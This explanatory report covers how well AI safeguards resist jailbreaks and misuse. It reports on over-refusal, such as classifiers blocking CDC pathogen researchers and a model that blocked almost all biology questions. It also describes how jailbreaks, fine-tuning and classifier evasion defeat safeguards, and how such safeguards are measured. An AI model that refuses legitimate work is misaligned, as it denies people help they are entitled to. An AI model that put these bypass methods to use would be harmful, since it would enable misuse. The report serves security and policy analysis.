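OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was less than 1%. With the safeguards working, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI made further changes. That final result covers only this jailbreak, and AISI's results suggest that others remained.

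GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5, but its own refusals were no stronger. When OpenAI tested the two models without their outer safeguards, they resisted jailbreaks about equally well. Sol also gave safe answers to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5's 95.8%. For that generation, OpenAI had concentrated on the systems around the model, including new classifiers that monitor its internal activity.

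### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI turned to strengthening the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques for Astra's stronger resistance to jailbreaks. The table shows how often several models refused to give unsafe help when tested on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Luna is the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, and Astra is the most capable.

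| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

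The older models' scores are low partly because OpenAI instructed other AI models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. The prompts therefore target weaknesses that Astra may not share.

Some of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation.

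Results from the GPT-6 family suggest that greater capability may help models resist jailbreaks once a developer has trained them to do so. Astra refused most often in every category, and Sol refused more often than Luna in all but one. However, Astra may have had more or better robustness training than the smaller models. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

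A persistent attacker could still get past a model with a 91.5% refusal rate. If someone had ten different prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. The test did not include classifiers and account bans, which would lower those odds in the released product.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. Over the same period, the share of harmless requests refused rose from about 1% to almost 5%.

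### When the target is ahead of the attacker

The competition data compare models but do not account for the attacker's ability. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured the capability of both attackers and targets. Their attackers were language models whose safety training they had removed so that the models wouldn't refuse. They studied more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets.

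Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 test requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The four attack methods imitated human testers, and a separate model judged the answers. Panfilov and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. It fell along an S-shaped curve as the target became more capable. When the attacker is far ahead, success is common and a slightly better target makes little difference. Success drops steeply as the target catches up and overtakes the attacker, then levels off near zero. For a typical target, the curve is:

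ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

Here *s* is the success rate, *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* is the target's, all written as fractions. The logarithms give more weight to differences near the top of the scale, so an improvement from 95% to 98% counts for more than one from 50% to 53%. The table shows success rates calculated from this formula.

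| Attacker's score | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% | Target scores 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 90% | 65% | 31% | 11% |
| 95% | 87% | 62% | 31% |

Under this formula, an attacker model as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time, however capable the two models are. A more capable target is safer only if the attacker has not improved as much.

### Why the two sets of results differ

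Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for the relationship between a target's exam score and its vulnerability, far above AISI's 0.097. They excluded four early Llama models because these were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted. They suspect safety training was the reason. The Llama 2 models also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. These exceptions fit Davies's view that a developer's effort can outweigh capability.

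The range of models may also matter. Panfilov and colleagues tested targets ranging from a small model with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. The competition seems to have involved mostly leading models, which differ less in capability, so any effect of capability would be harder to see.

The S-shaped curve suggests another possible reason. If the people in the competition were much better at jailbreaking than the models were at resisting, they would have been on the flat upper part of the curve, where a more capable target makes little difference. Capability would then have a visible effect only once models became much harder for people to deceive. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

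### Human testers and attackers with AI help

Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to predict how often people will succeed at jailbreaking future models. They assumed that a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam and would not improve. Under these assumptions, the tester would succeed on about 64% of requests to a model that scores 80% on the exam, 30% if the model scores 90%, and 2% if it scores 98%.

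If more capable models are harder for people to jailbreak, they would be safer from attackers who work without AI, but human red-teaming would also become less useful. Testers could miss a weakness that an attacker with a strong AI model could still exploit. Panfilov and colleagues therefore expect developers to rely more on automated testing.

But the prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%, far below the assumed human score. An exam is also a poor measure of someone's skill at jailbreaking, and people can apply what they learn from one success to the next request. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't suggest that experts have become ineffective, although those experts had hours to work and the prediction is based on up to 25 attempts at each request.

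Attackers who use AI can get better results without becoming more skilled themselves. In the table, when the score of an attacker's AI model rises from 80% to 95%, the attacker's success rate against a target that scores 90% rises from 10% to 62%. The target's safeguards have become less effective through no fault of its developer. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that companies retest the models they already offer whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

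AISI cites estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. If that lag translated into a constant gap in capability, attackers using open-weight models would do as well against each new closed model as they did against the last, and steadily better against older models that companies kept in service.

General exam scores may underestimate some attacker models. The attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, including psychology, and less with their scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion and an understanding of people help with jailbreaking, but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove it. If they are right, making a model more persuasive could make it a better attacker, even without adding to its knowledge of weapons or hacking.

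The curve could also underestimate how well a fairly weak model jailbreaks others if someone has trained it to do so. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red for this kind of testing, and it helped write the jailbreak prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to refuse. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier specialised attack models often did poorly against newer targets, so a criminal might have to keep retraining one.

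### What testers' hours leave out

Expert testers often have access that criminals lack. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI and four private red-teaming companies could read the reasoning of the system that checks for harmful content and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. AISI also had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. An equally skilled outsider would probably take longer to find the same jailbreak, because they would get much less information about why an attempt failed and could lose their account while searching.

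But most attackers don't have to find their own jailbreak. Once someone publishes one, a person with little skill may be able to copy it. AISI's expert copied a published jailbreak in 10 minutes with the first of its two biology models. The hours an expert spends finding a jailbreak therefore measure only how hard the first discovery was.

A successful jailbreak in a test doesn't necessarily mean that someone could cause harm. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that its measure of compliance does not show whether the information a model gives is accurate or whether a novice could use it. OpenAI's CyberGym test is more informative here because it counts the tasks a jailbroken model completes.

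Failed searches are also hard to interpret. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes an average of 200 expert hours to find, and is equally likely to turn up at any moment in the search. A team that searched for 40 hours would miss it 82% of the time, and four such teams working independently would all miss it 45% of the time. A well-funded group willing to search for months would probably find it.

Four private teams tested Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for success. OpenAI, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, then added protections against them. OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing does not mention AISI, whose testers had found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

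## What happens when safeguards can be removed altogether?

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the harm available is whatever harm the model can do. In the formula for extra harm, the chance of a bypass is effectively 100%. So far, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by several months. That lag limits the harm, but a closed model's safeguards can keep a particular capability away from attackers only until open-weight models have it too.

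### Why the safeguards don't last

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor private copies or recall them. Anyone who holds a copy can also undo its refusal training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this to the company's open-weight model gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A short round of further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could still answer difficult science questions. Similarly, removing safeguards barely changed accuracy in the safety-gap measurements by Dombrowski and colleagues. Once one person shares an altered copy, others can download it without repeating the work. "Uncensored" versions of many open models are already public.

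Hardware is still an obstacle for some people. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised equipment, while others run on a personal device. But this obstacle also shrinks with time. In *Open-weight models*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports its August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

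### How long the lead lasts

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no model was significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

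In July 2026, AISI reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's cyber index put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, so it isn't clear that the gap is still narrowing.

If open models stay four to seven months behind, they will match the closed models of April 2026, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, between August and November that year. AISI warns against predicting this from its results, because those two models were unusually large advances. But even if open models took twice as long to catch up, a capability guarded in a closed model today could be available without safeguards in little more than a year.

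As an invented example, suppose a new capability in a closed model would lead to 10 extra crimes a month without safeguards, and open-weight models match it after six months. Anyone the closed model's safeguards block can then switch to an open model. Safeguards that stop 90% of those crimes would prevent 54 of them in the first six months. Raising the figure to 99% would prevent about five more, while keeping it at 90% and delaying the open models by one month would prevent nine more.

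This lead time is useful only if defenders use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Safeguards on closed models may not preserve all of it. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a weaker open model on harmless outputs from a safeguarded model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

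### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing an open-weight model only as released can miss how dangerous someone could make it by modifying it. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as possible. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

For biology, they removed the refusals, improved the model's use of a web browser and trained it on specialist material. The altered model beat an approximate expert score on open-ended questions about biological threats, most of which the released version had refused to answer. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, although the two were about level in outside tests by SecureBio.

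Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers try to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, so a model can become better at hacking without being trained for it.

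OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model had not reached the company's "High" level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI designed the test and judged the result itself, but it used its best training methods to try to defeat its own safeguards.

### Newer models from China

Government researchers have since tested stronger open-weight models, though not with the same worst-case method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in 10 exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

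GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models tested, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Someone running the model privately could avoid much of that loss of detail by removing the refusal training. CAISI did not try this, so its results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

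A month after GLM-5.2 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a more capable model, Kimi K3. British and American government researchers tested it before Moonshot published the weights. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, averaged 16 steps, which is consistent with the other estimates of the lag.

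Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop the attempts. One success is too few to estimate a reliable success rate, and the network had no active defenders. The researchers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. Moonshot has since released the weights, TechInformed reports. Someone running the model privately could repeat the attempts without risking the loss of an account.

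Attackers do use such models. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). CrowdStrike's statement doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model. Later that month, Epoch AI reported a more direct measure of capability. GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser after the fixes became public but before users received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

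### Fine-tuning a closed model

Closed models have had a similar weakness. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can adapt a model to their own work without downloading it. In early 2025, FAR.AI used such services to remove the refusals from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request in the StrongREJECT test, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness. Afterwards, all scored above 80%.

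However, StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct. In one of FAR.AI's experiments, an altered DeepSeek model scored over 93% even though its answers had become noticeably worse.

The developer of a closed model can still respond, because the altered model runs on its servers. FAR.AI's researchers thought a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. It is unclear whether the current fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the same weakness, because the three models tested are now old.

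### Defences before release

A developer of open-weight models has to do most of its safety work before publishing them. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker who removes the safeguards gains less. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of this cut by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

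Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little, but this doesn't rule out benefits from removing the material altogether. Even then, an attacker could train the model on the missing documents or let it search for them online. Filtering is also less promising in cybersecurity, where dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

Some Chinese developers have begun to weaken their models' offensive abilities instead. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot did this with models released in late 2026. It is unclear how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore with further training.

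Developers can also delay releasing the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. A head start lets defenders repair such flaws before attackers get the model, but two weeks is short for organisations that are slow to install updates. The delay also does not protect against flaws found later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

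Withholding the weights is more effective than any of these measures, and some companies that used to publish their weights have started to withhold them. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek has said it may do the same with any model at or beyond the frontier in an area of risk, unless an internal analysis finds that the model stays safely short of the company's red lines. Outsiders may have no way to check such an analysis. According to a count cited in the same report, only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results.

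China's commerce ministry has also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the ban goes ahead and covers downloadable models, the lag could grow.

### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a closed service can't fully match. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model, and rely on a version that its developer can't change or withdraw. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheap, which helps attackers as much as anyone else. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

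Open-weight models can help defenders too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both points are reasonable, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more probably depends on how quickly the organisation under attack can act on what the model finds.

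Openness also limits the power of a few companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many safety warnings are sincere but points out that cheap open models threaten the businesses of the companies issuing those warnings. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google were late to sign an open letter Nvidia organised in July 2026 against restricting open weights, and that Anthropic did not sign it. Hedlin argues that the United States should develop safer open models, since most of the capable ones are now Chinese. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that US companies release open versions of their models on a regular schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the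 companies would get legal protection to cooperate on security.

The remaining argument is that an open model adds little risk while better models exist. Wallace and colleagues found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most biology tests, so they judged the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss to be small. They also warned that small increases in risk can accumulate.

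This argument is strongest when an equally capable open model is already available, and much weaker when the better models are all closed, because attackers must get past those models' safeguards to benefit from them. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what a jailbreak might give an attacker, which assumes that the jailbreak works and does not reduce quality. As closed models become harder to jailbreak, that assumption becomes less realistic, and an open model adds more to what attackers can do, even if it is months behind.

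## Can safeguards improve as fast as capabilities grow?

Safeguards can probably keep up with capabilities on one company's closed model, at least for a while, if the company spends enough on them and accepts that they will block some legitimate work. There is little evidence of this across the industry. Anthropic has made its safety classifiers far cheaper to run and probably harder to get past, but nobody has measured safeguards and capabilities on the same scale. When safeguards have fallen behind, companies have mostly compensated by restricting who can use a model or what it will do.

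### How the best classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of what a model may and may not help with. The list might allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model then writes examples of both allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Sharma and colleagues translated and rephrased these examples, disguised some of them as known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

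One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway, so this classifier has to predict from the unfinished text whether the full answer would be harmful.

In automated tests with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, but a difference that small could have been chance.

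Before those tests, 183 people spent two months trying to find a universal jailbreak for a stricter prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). The researchers traced one apparent success to a software error that let answers continue briefly after the classifier had flagged them. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

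In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version of the classifiers. They held for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or about 11 hours each. A safeguard that takes thousands of hours to defeat can therefore fail within a week if enough people attack it at once.

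The demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants received an automatic grade for each answer and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them.

### Cheaper, and probably harder to get past

The original classifiers read requests and answers separately, so they could miss an exchange that looks harmful only when the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better but cost 50% more to run.

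To cut the cost, they added a cheap first check called a probe. As a model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, and the probe is a weighted sum of them. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the check is almost free. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high, a full classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

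final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms lead only to a little extra computing. The probe and the full classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone.

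The table compares four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Red-team attempts | Flaws per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
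| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses roughly 1% as much computing as the model itself, down from 23.7% a year earlier.

The gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. At the first design's rate, the same number of attempts would have found about four, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between designs. Automated attacks have since defeated classifiers of this kind, including the third design in the table, for which outside experts found universal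 jailbreaks.

Anthropic also reports that the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, a drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that improvement seems to have come before the new design, because the version of the older design in the table already refused just 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

An average refusal rate across all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so scientists may notice the safeguards much more than most users do.

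### Who pays for the safety margin?

The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't report whether this delayed their work. But a refusal in such a situation could cause harm, and a count of blocked attacks would not include that harm.

Fixing a jailbreak can increase false alarms. Anthropic's patch for the Amazon bypass, for example, stops that technique over 99% of the time but flags more ordinary coding. The company had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, so neglect alone doesn't explain the extra false alarms.

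Some of the excess blocking was temporary, including Fable 5's block on almost all biology questions. In the weeks after the June launch, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. By August, the system was passing about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. The company says waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months.

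According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cyber safeguards in the version released in September also interrupt users of the company's coding tool about 60% less often. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development still goes to a weaker model.

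With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block a whole field first and learn to separate harmful from harmless requests later. This kept a dangerous capability out of public use while the safeguards caught up, but it also denied that capability to the people who had the best reasons to use it.

A developer could also score perfectly on jailbreak tests by making a model that refuses everything. To avoid rewarding this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

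### Watching accounts and paying for jailbreaks

Someone searching for a jailbreak usually fails many times first, and each failure can trigger a classifier. Companies can find and investigate accounts that trigger classifiers repeatedly, but they need records of what users typed, which many business customers don't want them to keep.

Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it began introducing in autumn 2026. The records stay on computers the customer controls, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. Anthropic says it can still detect and respond to misuse. The arrangement seems well suited to catching a rogue employee or a stolen account, but less suited to catching misuse by the customer's own management.

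Companies also pay people to report jailbreaks before others can exploit them. Anthropic gave $55,000 to the four participants who answered every question in its public demonstration. It is creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

The faster a jailbreak is patched, the less time attackers have to use it. Anthropic had its fix for the Amazon technique ready less than three weeks after the government restricted Fable 5. However, AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that a patch may stop one technique while similar ones still work.

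### Different limits for different users

Under tiered access, developers give vetted users abilities they withhold from the public. Anthropic combined its security programmes into one with three levels (defence, red team and special) in October 2026, according to the article *AI 기업 ‘최강 모델’ 전문가에 개방… 사이버 공격 전에 취약점 찾아낸다* in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (민, 2026). The permitted work ranges from analysing malicious software to testing critical infrastructure such as power and financial networks.

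The article also describes a test in which Anthropic ran 50 simulated attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 at two access levels. The safeguards stopped every task at the first stage under ordinary public access, while the same model completed 34 with red-team access. The article doesn't mention any attempt to jailbreak the public version, so the result shows how much the safeguards withhold from someone without a bypass, not how hard they are to defeat.

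OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defenders, and its Red tier is for authorised attack work such as penetration testing. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers in the Red tier. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that on the same day the company opened its previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to everyone in that tier.

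If a company vets its users, it doesn't have to judge their purpose from the wording of a request, but a vetted account becomes very valuable to steal. With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added stricter identity and account checks, and the model contacts the company more often when a request involves high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

The vetting excludes some defenders and limits others. When Claude Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to certain organisations in the United States. Some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

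### Why the two rates can't be divided

AISI measures cyber capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, estimated 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

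Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. How much better is hard to measure, because they completed almost all of the longest tasks and the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI also deliberately limits how much text a model can process on each task, which understates what the newest models can do.

The length of tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months if it doubles every 4.7 months. The time AISI's expert needed to jailbreak a model for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Dividing the second figure by the first would suggest that safeguards are improving 16 times as fast as capabilities.

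The same method gives the opposite result for cyberattacks. AISI took six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and often needed only hours for GPT-5.6, released in July. Jailbreaking did not become visibly harder over those three months, but capability would have grown by more than half if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Neither answer means much. The 40-fold rise was in biology, while the 4.7 months describes cyberattacks. The hours also measure different things. An attacker has to find a jailbreak only once but can benefit from it many times, so as a rough rule it is worth finding if:

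hours to find the jailbreak < number of uses × hours saved per use

AISI's simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. If a jailbroken model did all of that work, a jailbreak that took six hours to find would save the attacker time on its first use. A jailbreak that the attacker could use ten times before the developer patched it would save time even if it took almost 200 hours to find. Faster patching helps by reducing the number of uses.

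Under this rule, if the hours saved double every 4.7 months and the number of uses stays the same, the time needed to find a jailbreak must double just as often for safeguards to keep pace. If a safeguard takes seven hours to defeat today, then in a year it would have to take about 41 hours.

The rule leaves out the risk of arrest, the cost of running the model and the target's defences. It also doesn't fit people who couldn't carry out the attack without the model, because hours saved is the wrong measure for them. In a better comparison, the same testers would jailbreak successive models and record how much of the same harmful task each model could complete.

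### Why safeguards might keep up

Investment clearly improves safeguards. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers removes one reason not to use them, and OpenAI's extra training made GPT-6 Astra far more resistant than its predecessors to a fixed set of jailbreaks. But most of this evidence comes from the developers, and the independent tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were less encouraging.

Companies with weak safeguards may be able to strengthen them using existing defences. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the minimum standard that FAR.AI proposed alongside its leaderboard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. If that is right, much of the gap between companies' safeguards comes from how much each company chooses to do.

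Defenders also gain from stronger models. Seoul Shinmun reports that the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos used AI to find at least 129,000 software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, more than 33,000 of them serious. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

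These discoveries make people safer only after someone fixes the flaws and users install the updates. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws. But The Indian Express says only that Mozilla had begun to release fixes for Firefox and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches.

The Linux work reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability. An attacker who got past the safeguards on a similar model could presumably do the same work at a similar price. The results therefore indicate how much harm bypassing those safeguards could make available, as well as how much defenders can gain.

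### Why they might not

Anthropic's public demonstration showed that a single universal jailbreak can undo much of the work put into safeguards. In a real product, the damage depends on how long the jailbreak stays secret and whether the company notices the accounts using it. Even a quick patch may come too late to stop a cyberattack that a model can finish in hours, but patches and account bans have more time to work against a biological weapon, which would take much longer to make.

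Safeguards also differ widely between companies, and an attacker can choose the weakest. In a December 2026 comparison by Gray Swan, attacks that placed malicious instructions in a model's prompt to change its behaviour succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. This isn't quite the same as a user asking for forbidden help, but Cisco found a similar range with jailbreaks.

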